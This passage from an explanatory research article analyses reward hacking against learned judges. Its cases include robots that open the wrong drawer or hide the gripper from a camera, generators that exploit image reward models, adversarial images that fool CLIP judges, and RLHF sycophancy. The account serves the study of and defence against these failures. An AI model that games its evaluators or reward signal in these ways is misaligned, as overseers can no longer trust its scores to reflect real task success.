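The tilt has almost doubled the success rate and raised wrong-object failures by nearly two thirds, while the other failures have become less frequent. If the reward were instead 1 for a success and 0 for anything else, the same formula at the same strength would give 61% successes and only 7% wrong-object failures. If any score above 0.5 counts as a success, wrong-object failures are false positives, and the exploitation measure $E$ is $0.23-0.07=0.16$. A judge can therefore be exploited even if it ranks successes above every kind of failure.

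The rule's result also depends on the policy. Suppose a more skilful policy succeeded in 90% of attempts, with 5% wrong-object failures and 5% other failures, and Robometer gave the same three scores. The average score would be 0.616, just above the 0.61 for a wrong-object failure, so weak optimization would make wrong-object failures slightly rarer.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the same condition for chat models that agree with a user's false belief. They tested it on reward models trained on human preferences. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the false belief and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of questions. The researchers then drew several answers from an ordinary chat model and kept the highest-scoring one. Drawing more answers made agreement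 with the false belief more common on the questions where endorsing answers had scored higher, and rarer on the others. This selection favors high-scoring answers, as training does, but it leaves the chat model itself unchanged.

An outcome's average score should be compared with the overall average only if that outcome can replace any other attempt. In a second task of Luo and colleagues, a robot had to stack a red cube on a block and leave a similar cube alone. The starting policy chose a cube largely by its position, so when it shifted toward one position it gave up stacks from the other. In one arrangement, wrong-object stacks averaged 0.52, which was well above the overall 0.34 and so would predict growth, but below the 0.73 of correct stacks, which would predict decline. After training on Robometer, wrong-object stacks fell from 18% of attempts to none. The relevant average is that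 of the outcomes a failure competes with, and identifying them takes some knowledge of the policy.

### Strong optimization: the very top of the scores

The second starting policy of Luo and colleagues worked on a different drawer layout and already had some training on learned rewards. It succeeded in 23.0% of attempts, and Robometer gave these successes an average score of 0.63. Wrong-object failures made up 16.6% of attempts and in this case scored higher than successes, averaging 0.70. The remaining 60.4% averaged about 0.13. The table applies the tilt to both policies, again with a single score per outcome type.

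| Starting policy | $1/\beta$ | Successes | Wrong-object failures | Other failures | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 17.2% | 14.1% | 68.7% | 0.32 |
| First | 2 | 29.7% | 23.0% | 47.3% | 0.42 |
| First | 10 | 60.7% | 36.9% | 2.4% | 0.62 |
| First | 50 | 84.5% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.64 |
| Second | 0 | 23.0% | 16.6% | 60.4% | 0.34 |
| Second | 2 | 35.8% | 29.7% | 34.5% | 0.48 |
| Second | 10 | 40.5% | 58.8% | 0.7% | 0.67 |
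| Second | 50 | 4.0% | 96.0% | 0.0% | 0.70 |

At $1/\beta=2$ the second policy looks much like the first, with successes up to about 36%. The success rate peaks at 45% when $1/\beta$ is about 5.7. Beyond a $1/\beta$ of about 22, the policy is worse than it was before training. At $1/\beta=50$ successes have fallen to about 4%, and nearly every attempt opens the wrong drawer. At any strength, a type of outcome becomes more frequent if its average score under the current, already tilted policy exceeds that policy's overall average. Once the low-scoring failures are mostly gone, the overall average passes that of the successes, at about 0.63, and successes become less frequent. In this pattern, known as overoptimization, the average judge score never falls, because it rises with $1/\beta$ at a rate equal to the variance of the scores, which cannot be negative.

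Lyu and colleagues saw a similar reversal in text. In three of their runs, the policy adopted one trick and later replaced it with another that the judge accepted more often. Once the first trick filled most of each group of answers, the group's average came close to that trick's acceptance rate, so only answers that the judge accepted more often could still gain an advantage.

In the table, the first policy's wrong-object failures peak at about 37% and then decline under strong optimization. That decline assumes every success scores 0.64 and every wrong-object failure scores 0.61. Real scores overlap, and for this policy Robometer barely separated the two types. When scores vary within a type, the result of strong optimization depends on which type has the highest scores, not on the averages. Luo and colleagues collected 20,992 attempts by the second starting policy and the policies they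 had trained from it. Successes outnumbered wrong-object failures by 6,340 to 3,636, but 13 of the 16 attempts with the highest Robometer scores were wrong-object failures.

The role of the top scores is easier to see in a simpler procedure, where the second robot makes several attempts and Robometer picks the one with the highest score. With the single scores used above, Robometer picks a success only if no attempt opens the wrong drawer. With three attempts, it picks a success 36% of the time, up from 23%. With sixteen attempts, it picks one only 5% of the time, because at least one attempt has almost certainly opened the wrong drawer.

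Luo and colleagues also reached this regime in actual training. In one experiment, they left the robot's network unchanged and trained only a selector, which picked one of 24 fixed sets of random numbers from which the network generates its movements. In one GRPO run, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. The same selector trained on the simulator's signal reached 54 successes, so the 24 sets included good choices.

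Shapira and colleagues point out that whether a failure becomes rarer or more common can depend on the strength of optimization. In a hypothetical case, 10% of attempts are one type of failure. Of these, 95% score 0 and 5% fool the judge and score 1. All other attempts score 0.6. Because the failures average 0.05, weak optimization reduces their share to 4% at $1/\beta=2$. Stronger optimization raises it to 23% at $1/\beta=10$ and 94% at $1/\beta=20$. Comparing average scores before training would not have predicted this increase.

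How much a policy can gain from a judge's rare error depends on the range of the scores. If they lie between 0 and 1, the tilt can multiply the odds of one attempt against another by at most $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 7.4 at $1/\beta=2$ and about 22,000 at $1/\beta=10$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies unbounded scores. If extreme scores are not rare enough (a heavy-tailed distribution), a policy can raise its average score without limit, with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true reward. Suppose one answer in a million scores 1,000. A policy that gives it once in a thousand answers instead raises its average score by about 1, at a KL divergence of only about 0.006, so a KL penalty gives little protection. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores consistent with lighter tails, and they note that a bounded score rules out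 the extreme case. The raw difference between two logits is unbounded, so it helps to squeeze it into the range from 0 to 1 before using it as a reward.

### Where real training departs from the tilt

Korbak and colleagues show that without a KL penalty, the optimal policy produces only the highest-scoring output, or only those tied for the highest score. Real runs stop well before that point, and the length of training partly plays the role of $1/\beta$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that solving the penalized problem $k$ times, each time starting from the previous solution, gives the same result as a single tilt of strength $k/\beta$. Twenty-five rounds at $1/\beta=2$ would thus take the second robot from 36% successes to 4%. In that paper's experiments, the two methods reached similar judge scores, but the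 true reward was significantly higher after repeated rounds than after one strong tilt, a difference the formula does not predict.

The formula also assumes that each answer's probability can change independently, but a neural network uses the same weights for all its answers. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, measured the effect of this by training a network small enough to compute every probability exactly. They used 64 multiplication problems and a checker that accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer to each. Both answers earn the same reward, so under the tilt the wrong answers' share of all accepted answers should stay at its starting value of about 13%. When each wrong answer passed on only one problem, the share fell to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer passed on all 64, the share averaged 16% over ten runs, with individual runs between 2% and 56%,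 and steps three times as large raised it by 60 percentage points. An update that makes a wrong answer more likely on one problem tends to make it more likely on the others, while training on problems where the checker rejects that answer makes it less likely again. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer mattered. These results suggest that a trick that works on nearly every prompt will spread faster than the tilt predicts, though Li and colleagues have not tested this on full-sized language models.

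Luo and colleagues compared the tilt with full training of the robot's network. They reweighted the 512 starting attempts, each with its own score, until the average score had risen as much as it did in training. For the first policy, this predicted 9.7 points more successes and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures, and training produced 10.0 and 10.2. The single-score version would have predicted about 16 and 11 points for the same rise, which is too high because some of the rise in real scores comes from shifts toward better-scoring attempts within each type. For the second policy, the reweighted attempts predicted 4.1 points more successes, but training produced 8.4. When the reward was instead a classifier trained on simulator labels, the predicted gain was 33.3 points and the actual gain was 15.9. The formula correctly predicts the direction of the large changes, but their size can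 be off by a factor of two.

The tilt only redistributes probability among behaviours the starting policy already produces, so anything with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, however highly the judge would score it. Training also creates new behaviour. A robot that gets better at gripping handles can open drawers it couldn't open at the start, including wrong ones, and the judge's errors on those attempts then begin to affect training.

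For very rare behaviour, the formula errs in the opposite direction. The robot made 5,040 attempts per training run, so a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 attempts had only about a 5% chance of appearing at all, even though the formula treats it as available from the start. Training cannot reinforce an error until the policy produces it. Lyu and colleagues therefore predict which trick a policy takes up first from each trick's exposure, which combines how often the starting policy produces the trick with how often the judge accepts it. A policy that explores more, by acting more randomly or making more attempts, is likely to find more of the judge's errors.

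## Images that a visual judge scores too highly

The robot in the drawer example fooled its judge by hiding the gap from the camera. In 2017, a simulated robot fooled human judges in much the same way. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues had a person repeatedly watch two short clips of an agent and choose the one that looked closer to the goal. A network learned a reward function from these choices, and the agent trained on that function. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), one robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators estimate depth.

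The trick works because a camera discards most information about depth. Take a point that lies $X$ to the side of the camera's axis, $Y$ above it and $Z$ in front of the camera. Ignoring lens distortion, it appears in the image at

$$(u,v)=\left(\frac{fX}{Z},\ \frac{fY}{Z}\right)$$

where $f$ is the focal length. Doubling $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ together changes nothing, so all points on a straight line from the camera land on the same spot. A gripper that stops 10 cm short of an object one metre away can therefore line up with it exactly. The image still contains weaker clues, such as shadows and the gripper's apparent size, which is about 11% larger at 0.9 m than at 1 m. Any judge with a single view, human or not, has to rely on these to tell a grasp from a near miss.

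### Reaching along the line of sight

A 2025 Stanford course project looked for the same illusion with a vision-language model as the judge. In the simulated task FetchReach, a robot arm has to bring its gripper to a red sphere. The judge, Google's open 27-billion-parameter model Gemma-3, returned a number for each camera image.

Before any training, the students placed the gripper at various positions and compared the judge's rewards with the true distance to the sphere. When the gripper and sphere lay in a plane parallel to the image, the correlation between reward and closeness was 0.6. It was −0.2 when they differed only in depth, and 0.1 for random positions. The students then trained an agent on these rewards and tested it on 100 random targets. More than 80% of the final gripper positions lay in a narrow corridor that ran from the camera through the sphere, and only 7% of attempts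 succeeded by ending within 0.05 units of the sphere. Gemma-3 had been a good judge in two grid worlds without depth, with success rates of 100% and 93%.

To fix this, the students showed the judge a front view in half of the parallel simulations and a side view in the other half. Success rose to 41%, and 95% of attempts ended within 0.12 units of the sphere. If the gripper stops short of the sphere along the front camera's line of sight, the front view shows almost no gap, but a camera at a right angle shows the full gap. An agent that cannot tell which camera is in use loses reward for the gap in about half of its attempts, and it can avoid that loss only by closing the gap.

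The students' prompt caused much of the problem. They defined the reward as the negative distance in pixels between the gripper and the sphere, and wrote that an invisible sphere must be behind the gripper and is probably close to it. A judge that followed this prompt perfectly would give the top reward to a gripper anywhere on the line between the camera and the sphere. The agent did exploit its reward, but because the prompt was about distance in the image, the experiment doesn't show that Gemma-3 is unable to judge depth. The weak correlation of 0.6 in the parallel plane is more clearly the judge's fault, since pixel distance there should follow true distance closely.

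Some of the project's figures are also inconsistent. The results section gives a success rate of 7%, but the discussion gives 0%. The students describe the fall in correlation from 0.6 to −0.2 as a 60% drop. For the final offsets between gripper and sphere, they report correlations of 0.90 between $x$ and $y$, 0.39 between $x$ and $z$, and −0.49 between $y$ and $z$, and they call the last two near zero. No data set can have all three correlations, because given the first two, the third cannot be lower than about −0.05. At least one is wrong, perhaps only in its sign.

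The project covers one environment, and runs took more than 30 hours, so the students had time for only a few. They report first solving all their environments with the ordinary rewards, which is a rough true-reward control, but they give no success rate for FetchReach. The direction of the result is believable because the depth test predicted the corridor and a second view mostly removed it, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

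### A judge that announces success too early

Gumbsch and colleagues studied a judge that often reported success too soon, for example as soon as the robot had picked up the object it was supposed to place. The judge was the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba. It received five frames of the attempt and the task sentence, and answered 1 or 0. In the simulated task Assemble-Nut, a robot has to pick up a nut and put it onto a peg. Their robot collected more and more reward on this task without ever succeeding. In this demonstration the judge scored every time step, which gave the policy many chances to be rewarded for a false positive.

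To measure the judge's errors, Gumbsch and colleagues cut each expert demonstration into clips that all start at the first step, each one step longer than the last. A clip counts as finished if the task is complete in its last frame. On Assemble-Nut, the judge accepted 5.3% of the unfinished clips and 0.6% of the finished ones. Although the false-positive rate was low, an unfinished assembly was about nine times as likely to earn the reward as a finished one. Under the rule for weak optimization, successes should become less frequent because they score below the average attempt.

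Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the judge's weights alone and rewrites its instruction before training starts. A second vision-language model receives the current instruction, one labelled demonstration, the judge's error rates and five clips that the judge got wrong, and proposes a new instruction. Demo2Reward keeps the proposal if it improves the score

$$\hat{\mathcal O}=\text{TNR}+0.01\,\text{TPR}$$

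where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. The weight of 0.01 puts nearly all the emphasis on false positives. Lowering the FPR by a single percentage point is worth as much as raising TPR from 0 to 100%. An instruction that makes the judge reject everything already scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and a search that found such an instruction rarely recovered. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore ran ten searches of 100 steps for each task and kept the best result.

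The table shows what the rewriting did on four simulated tasks, with three demonstrations for each.

| Task | Finished clips accepted, before | Finished clips accepted, after | Unfinished clips accepted, before | Unfinished clips accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble-Nut | 0.6% | 14.9% | 5.3% | 0% |
| PickPlace-Can | 100% | 68.8% | 26.1% | 0% |
| NutAssembly-Square | 33.3% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 0% |
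| Stick-Pull | 0% | 41.3% | 0% | 0% |

The rewritten instructions eliminated false positives in every task but made the judge miss more successes in two of them. These results come from the same demonstrations used to select the instructions, and an expert's unfinished clips contain few of the mistakes that a learning robot makes. For PickPlace-Can, the original instruction asked for the can to go into its corresponding container. The rewritten one accepts any compartment, as long as the can sits firmly and the gripper has let go, so a robot could satisfy it by dropping the can into the wrong compartment. This change would not have caused false positives in the demonstrations, since the experts presumably always chose the right compartment.

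Some of the rewritten instructions are odd. The one for Stick-Pull calls a blue stick red, which Gumbsch and colleagues attribute to how the judge perceives the scene. They accept such descriptions because the judge answers more accurately with them, but they warn that an instruction may stop working if the visual conditions change between the demonstrations and training.

The rewritten instructions led to better policies. Gumbsch and colleagues trained the policies with a method that starts by imitating the demonstrations, and this time the judge gave its reward only at the end of each attempt. On four tasks from the simulated benchmark MetaWorld, with ten runs each, policies trained on the true reward peaked at around 60–80% success. The rewritten instructions raised success by up to 40% compared with other model-based rewards, and came close to the true reward when the task was to push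 a mug under a coffee machine. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the rewritten instruction gave a 20% higher success rate than the original after about 100 attempts, and did about as well as a hand-written reward based on the gripper's position. This last comparison used three runs per reward.

Better policies are good evidence that the new instructions make better rewards. They are weaker evidence that the policies stopped finding false positives, because Gumbsch and colleagues did not count how many of the trained policies' failures the judge accepted.

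### Events that never happened

Training a model on robot data does not remove such errors. Lee and colleagues examined three scores by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, including those for the two drawer attempts, where it had scored the failure above the success. They then asked the model to describe each video in detail. It wrote that in the failed attempt the gripper's fingers had closed around the handle and the arm had dragged the box along, although the drawer had stayed shut. Its description of the successful attempt ended with the gripper in front of the handle, apparently about to grasp it.

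In the third video, the robot was supposed to put a toy monkey on a yellow towel. The last frame shows the monkey hanging above the towel, still in the gripper. The model gave this 5 out of 5 and wrote that the gripper had placed the toy on the cloth. In all three cases, the model named the objects correctly but was wrong about the event that determined success. Lee and colleagues suggest that, for the failed drawer attempt, the model inferred a typical sequence of events from partial evidence. They requested the descriptions separately from the scores, so the descriptions may not reflect how the model chose its scores.

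These are three selected examples, so they don't show how common such errors are. Across 2,831 robot videos, the model's scores were off by an average of 0.91 points on a 1-to-5 scale, ranking it eleventh of the 22 models tested.

Lee and colleagues also used Gemini's scores to train a real robot. Over 20 trials, success rose from 5% to 10% on the monkey task and from 10% to 45% on the drawer task. When a person gave the rewards, success reached 75% and 90%. Training with RoboReward-8B, their own judge, came closer to these figures than training with Gemini. The shortfall doesn't prove that the robot exploited the judge, because a judge that misses real successes also slows learning, and the researchers don't report how many failures scored highly before and after training.

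### What a robot can show its judge

People can see what each of these images shows and why a judge might get it wrong. Neural networks also make errors on adversarial images, which are optimized to produce a particular output and may contain patterns that mean nothing to people. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes a procedure that starts with an almost uniformly grey image and adjusts its pixels for 500 steps to bring the image's vector as close as possible to the vector of a chosen sentence. With ordinary CLIP-type encoders, people cannot interpret the resulting image, but a CLIP judge would give it a high score for that sentence because the two vectors are close.

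An adversarial image does not have to look like noise. *FoCLIP* (2025) optimized images to raise their CLIP scores. Plain gradient descent left noise-like artifacts, but the paper's method reached an average score of nearly 0.66 with images almost as clear as a version that scored only 0.32. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) penalized isolated pixel noise, and the images' CLIP vectors still changed substantially.

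All of these methods use the judge's weights to calculate how to change each pixel. A reinforcement-learning agent normally receives only the score, and a robot can change the image only by moving things. Gumbsch and colleagues gave their judge images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers per image. In FetchReach, the gripper's position has three coordinates, so for a given target the images that the agent can produce form a roughly three-dimensional surface in a 150,528-dimensional space.

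If the direction in which the score rises fastest were unrelated to the gripper's movement, moving the gripper would typically capture only about $\sqrt{3/150{,}528}$, or 0.4%, of that slope. The true share is probably much larger because real judges respond to where the gripper is. But this extra response is to the position of a visible object, and the FetchReach agent found an error of that kind. All the failures in the robot experiments above are of the same kind, and a person could recognize each of them from another camera or by looking longer.

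The protection comes from the scene, so a different scene could weaken it. *RefCloth* (2026) optimized the pattern on a simulated tablecloth to disrupt robot policies that work from camera images and a written instruction. A cloth optimized against one policy, then used unchanged on two others, lowered their success rates by 62.5 and 43.75 percentage points compared with an unoptimized cloth. Random patterns of matching strength and variation reduced success far less. The optimized cloth also worked on unseen tasks, with one of the cameras moving with the robot's wrist.

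This shows that a meaningless pattern can have a strong effect as an ordinary object in the scene. But the researchers designed the pattern with access to a policy's weights, to target that policy rather than a judge. To exploit a judge this way, a robot would need something like a printed pattern within reach, and would have to discover its effect by chance before training could reinforce it. An agent that operates a computer has more opportunity to show a judge such a pattern, because the pages and files it opens can fill most of a screenshot.

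### Generators that control every pixel

An image generator can in principle produce any image. When researchers train one on a judge's score, the prompt is the task and the whole image is the action, so no physical constraint prevents the policy from producing an adversarial image. Earlier training still matters, because the generator has already learned to produce pictures like those people make.

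Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the open image generator Janus-Pro on different rewards. These included HPS, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between images; an object detector; and ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The one-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro trained for about 3,000 steps on each reward, but its scores under HPS began to collapse shortly after step 1,200.

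Generators trained on HPS drifted toward vivid, oversaturated colours. Those trained on the detector or on ORM produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. With every reward, the generators also produced structural errors such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To test whether the judges detect such errors, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompt, one clean and one with artifacts. A judge gets one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie, so the average is a pairwise AUROC. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs and the flawed one higher in 94, for an average of 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. ORM gave equal scores in 149 pairs. ImageReward did best among the existing scores, with 0.68, while a score for general aesthetic quality reached only 0.42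 because it rated the flawed image higher more often than the clean one. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS gave the clean image 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290, while ORM gave them 0.60 and 1.0.

Hong and colleagues then tested the trained generators on WISE, a benchmark in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scores images for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. The last row adds ArtifactReward, a reward they built by asking a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts. They tuned the wording of this question on about 200 labelled images.

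| Generator | Reward in training | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B | None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Janus-Pro-1B | HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

Training on HPS improved the small generator on all three measures. It raised the larger generator's aesthetic quality but pushed realism and consistency below their starting values, as in overoptimization. Training the larger generator on ORM raised all three, so the claim that every reward led to hacking depends on the artifacts in the images as well as the benchmark. The small generator trained on HPS resembles the drawer robot, which became better at its task and also exploited its judge more. The larger generator started with more realism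 to lose, and a single pair of sizes is little evidence about the effect of scale.

These experiments also have no true reward. The realism scores come from GPT-4o, which is another judge, and they are too high if it also overlooks duplicated limbs. This makes the fall in the larger generator's realism score more convincing than the rise in the smaller one's.

Other experiments with image generators found similar drift. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the training score and a held-out score rose together at first, and then the held-out score stalled or fell. The reward model favoured pictures with people, and the generator sometimes added people the prompt had not mentioned. It also drifted toward an anime style whenever the prompt did not ask for realism. Two generators with about the same score can also differ clearly in quality. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) compared its training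 method with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators, at similar benchmark scores. When both trained on PickScore, another CLIP model fine-tuned on human preferences, the new method won 70% of the comparisons on image quality.

*GARDO* gives an example closer to meaningless patterns. A generator trained with Flow-GRPO, using rewards from a program that reads text in images, learned to write the requested words on a shop sign, but its pictures became noisy, with blurred backgrounds. The program scored only the words, so the rest of the picture could deteriorate without lowering the reward. *GARDO* also mentions that earlier generators had earned high scores with visual noise and extreme saturation.

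*GARDO* attributes such results to images unlike those the reward model was trained on, and tries to detect them by measuring disagreement between judges. For each image, it calculates the share of the batch that the image beats on the training score, then subtracts the average share it beats under two other judges. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training score but an average of 40% under the others gets a value of 0.55 and counts as suspicious. The paper reports that applying a KL penalty to only the most suspicious 10% or so of images was enough to prevent hacking. But the two other judges are ImageReward and the aesthetic score, and Hong and colleagues found that the aesthetic score preferred flawed images. This method can detect an image that only one judge overrates, but it would probably miss a duplicated limb that none of the three judges penalizes.

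Even with control over every pixel, the generators in these experiments mostly produced recognizable pictures with exaggerated or broken features. The exponential tilt may explain this. A generator trained on real pictures is very unlikely to produce patterned noise at the start, but it produces oversaturated colours and extra arms often enough for training to find and reinforce them. Direct pixel optimization doesn't start from such a distribution, and it also uses the judge's gradient.

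*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) is a case against the idea that generators exploit a judge most when they train directly on its gradients. Hong and colleagues cite earlier researchers who suspected this. The method trains a video generator by passing gradients through a frozen vision-language model that gives feedback on several aspects of the video. Over a long training run, it was the only method tested that always stayed above the untrained generator on VBench-2.0, an automated video benchmark. The paper suggests that fine-tuning a model to output a single preference score weakens its general understanding of video, so that it relies on superficial cues, whereas a frozen general model keeps that understanding. Scoring several aspects at once could also make the reward harder to exploit, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

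## Trajectories that resemble success

A robot controls its images far less than an image generator does, but it can still perform an action that closely resembles the requested one. Suppose a robot told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet opens the upper one. A video shows the arm reach for a handle, grip it and pull a drawer out. The camera angle hides nothing, so anyone who checks which drawer moved can see the mistake. In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues measured how training on a judge affects such wrong-object failures, using simulator state as the true reward, and then ran the trained policies on a physical robot.

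### How the two judges learned to score robots

The drawer experiments used two frozen judges, Robometer and RoboReward-8B. The developers of both had tried to make the score depend on the instruction.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built *Robometer* by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on more than a million recordings of robots and people. For each frame, Robometer estimates the task's progress and the probability that the task is complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which one carries out the instruction better. To teach it to recognise the wrong task, the researchers paired videos that had different instructions, kept one of the instructions, labelled the matching video as better and set the other video's progress to 0. They drew these pairs from the whole dataset, so most probably showed quite different activities, such as folding a towel and opening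 a drawer, and few would have shown someone opening two different drawers of the same cabinet.

Lee and colleagues made negative examples for RoboReward-8B by pairing successful videos with new instructions, written by language models, that the videos satisfied only partly or not at all. Each instruction came with a score from 1 to 5. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot might be paired with the instruction to clean the pot and a score of 1. The scoring rules also give a 1 when the robot handles the wrong object, but the prompt for planning these instructions describes that case as handling "a completely different object". For scores of 3 and 4, the prompt forbids switching to another instance of the target and gives an upper cabinet door as an example. The neighbouring drawer was therefore probably a rare negative example here too.

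Liang and colleagues had already noticed the problem in the smaller RoboReward-4B. They trained a robot arm on a pick-and-place task with each judge, and success rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer but only to 55% with RoboReward-4B. They attributed the gap to RoboReward often giving top scores to unrelated behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object, which ended attempts early and reinforced the mistake. They report that the robot trained with Robometer learned to avoid moving the wrong object. Luo and colleagues found the same kind of error in Robometer.

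### Opening the wrong drawer

The robot in the simulated drawer task used a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into a short series of movements over several refinement steps. The policy had learned only from demonstrations. Luo and colleagues tried it on twelve drawer layouts, eight attempts each, and chose the most successful layout among those where it succeeded two to six times, so that it could either improve or get worse. The upper drawer started partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. It counted as a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer did not reach 54 mm and the upper one moved more than 20 mm further out.

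Each training run used PPO and 5,040 attempts, but the rewards differed. The judges scored each attempt from eight camera frames. The control reward was how far the middle drawer had opened, as a share of 54 mm. The researchers also tried the training recipe that Liang and colleagues published with Robometer. It subtracts one point per step, adds the predicted progress, and stops counting once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. The table shows how outcomes changed, in percentage points, based on 512 test attempts per policy. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

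| Reward in training | Successes | Wrong-object failures | All attempts that opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

The last column includes successes in which the robot opened both drawers, so the judge-trained policies did not merely shift their mistakes into another category. The pattern also held when the researchers replaced the 20 mm cut-off with others between 5 and 40 mm.

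The table's figures for Robometer and for true completion come from five runs each. Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison with three more runs per reward on a second machine. Wrong-object failures rose by at least 7.4 points in the eight Robometer runs and by at most 4.1 points in the eight completion runs, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

Although the published recipe rewards progress throughout the attempt, 89% of wrong-object failures triggered its success test in a related set of drawer attempts, compared with only 73% of successes. The wrong drawer also triggered the test earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for the right one, so the robot avoided more of the per-step penalty by opening the wrong drawer.

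The researchers compared attempts with the same random seed before and after training to see where the new wrong-object failures came from. They did this for their second starting policy, which already had some training on learned rewards. Over five Robometer runs, 302 attempts that had failed in other ways became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, while 50 wrong-object failures became successes. The robot got better at opening drawers in general rather than giving up correct behaviour for a trick, and Robometer's score did little to steer it to the middle drawer.

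This makes the problem hard to avoid by stopping training early. When overoptimization sets in, an experimenter can go back to the point where the true reward peaked, but here successes and wrong-object failures rose together from the start. After 10, 20, 30 and 40 rounds of training, successes were up by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points, and wrong-object failures by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8.

### On a physical robot

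Luo and colleagues tested seven of these policies on a Franka Research 3 robot arm, with a cabinet built to the simulation's scale and no further training on the robot. The seven were the starting policy, three policies trained on Robometer and three trained on true completion. In each of 120 rounds, they ran the starting policy, one Robometer policy and one completion policy in random order.

| Policy | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
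|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained groups differed by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 points. Each Robometer policy opened the wrong drawer in 9 to 11 of its 40 trials, while no completion policy did so more than 5 times. The difference in successes is well within the margin of error.

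All the training took place in simulation, so this shows that the bad habit transfers to a real robot. It does not show a robot learning the habit from real camera images. However, Robometer also scored videos of the starting policy's 120 physical trials, and its scores averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all trials. The judge therefore overrates the wrong drawer on real footage too, although the trials included only 10 wrong-object failures and 13 successes.

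### How a good average hid the error

An experimenter who tested Robometer on the starting policy's attempts would have been reassured, since it separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.850. Against wrong-object failures alone, the AUROC was 0.539. The overall figure is an average over the two kinds of failure, weighted by how common each is. If $w$ is the share of wrong-object failures among all failures, then

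$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{all}}=w\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}+(1-w)\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{other}}$$

where the two terms on the right compare successes with wrong-object failures and with other failures. The starting policy had 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so $w$ is 0.17. Robometer separated successes from the other failures with an AUROC of 0.914, which gives $0.17\times 0.539+0.83\times 0.914\approx 0.850$. Most of those other failures made little progress and were easy to reject. Even a judge that ranked every wrong-object failure above every success would have scored 0.76 on these attempts.

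The rise in successes is also reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the robot learned to act on the right object. Lee and colleagues found that more accurate judges produce better policies, but they measured policies by success rate, which also rose in the drawer experiment. Improving a judge can therefore be worthwhile for raising the success rate, even if the judge still teaches a robot to act on the wrong object.

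Luo and colleagues tested what Robometer's score depended on by rescoring 3,584 drawer attempts with only the instruction changed. With "pick up the cup", the average score fell below 0.02 for every type of outcome, so the score clearly depends on the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", however, attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that had correctly opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. RoboReward-8B also scored the wrong drawer higher, with 4.91 out of 5 for the middle drawer and 4.83 for the top one.

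Subtracting the score under the wrong instruction from the score under the right one made this worse, and successes ranked above wrong-object failures only 19% of the time. Luo and colleagues conclude that judges need training examples in which a robot performs the same action on a different object in the same scene.

### Predictions made before training

The same researchers used the exponential tilt to predict where such failures would become more common, by comparing a failure's average score with the average score of competing outcomes. The stacking task is the harder test because a wrong-object failure there competes with correct stacks rather than with every other attempt.

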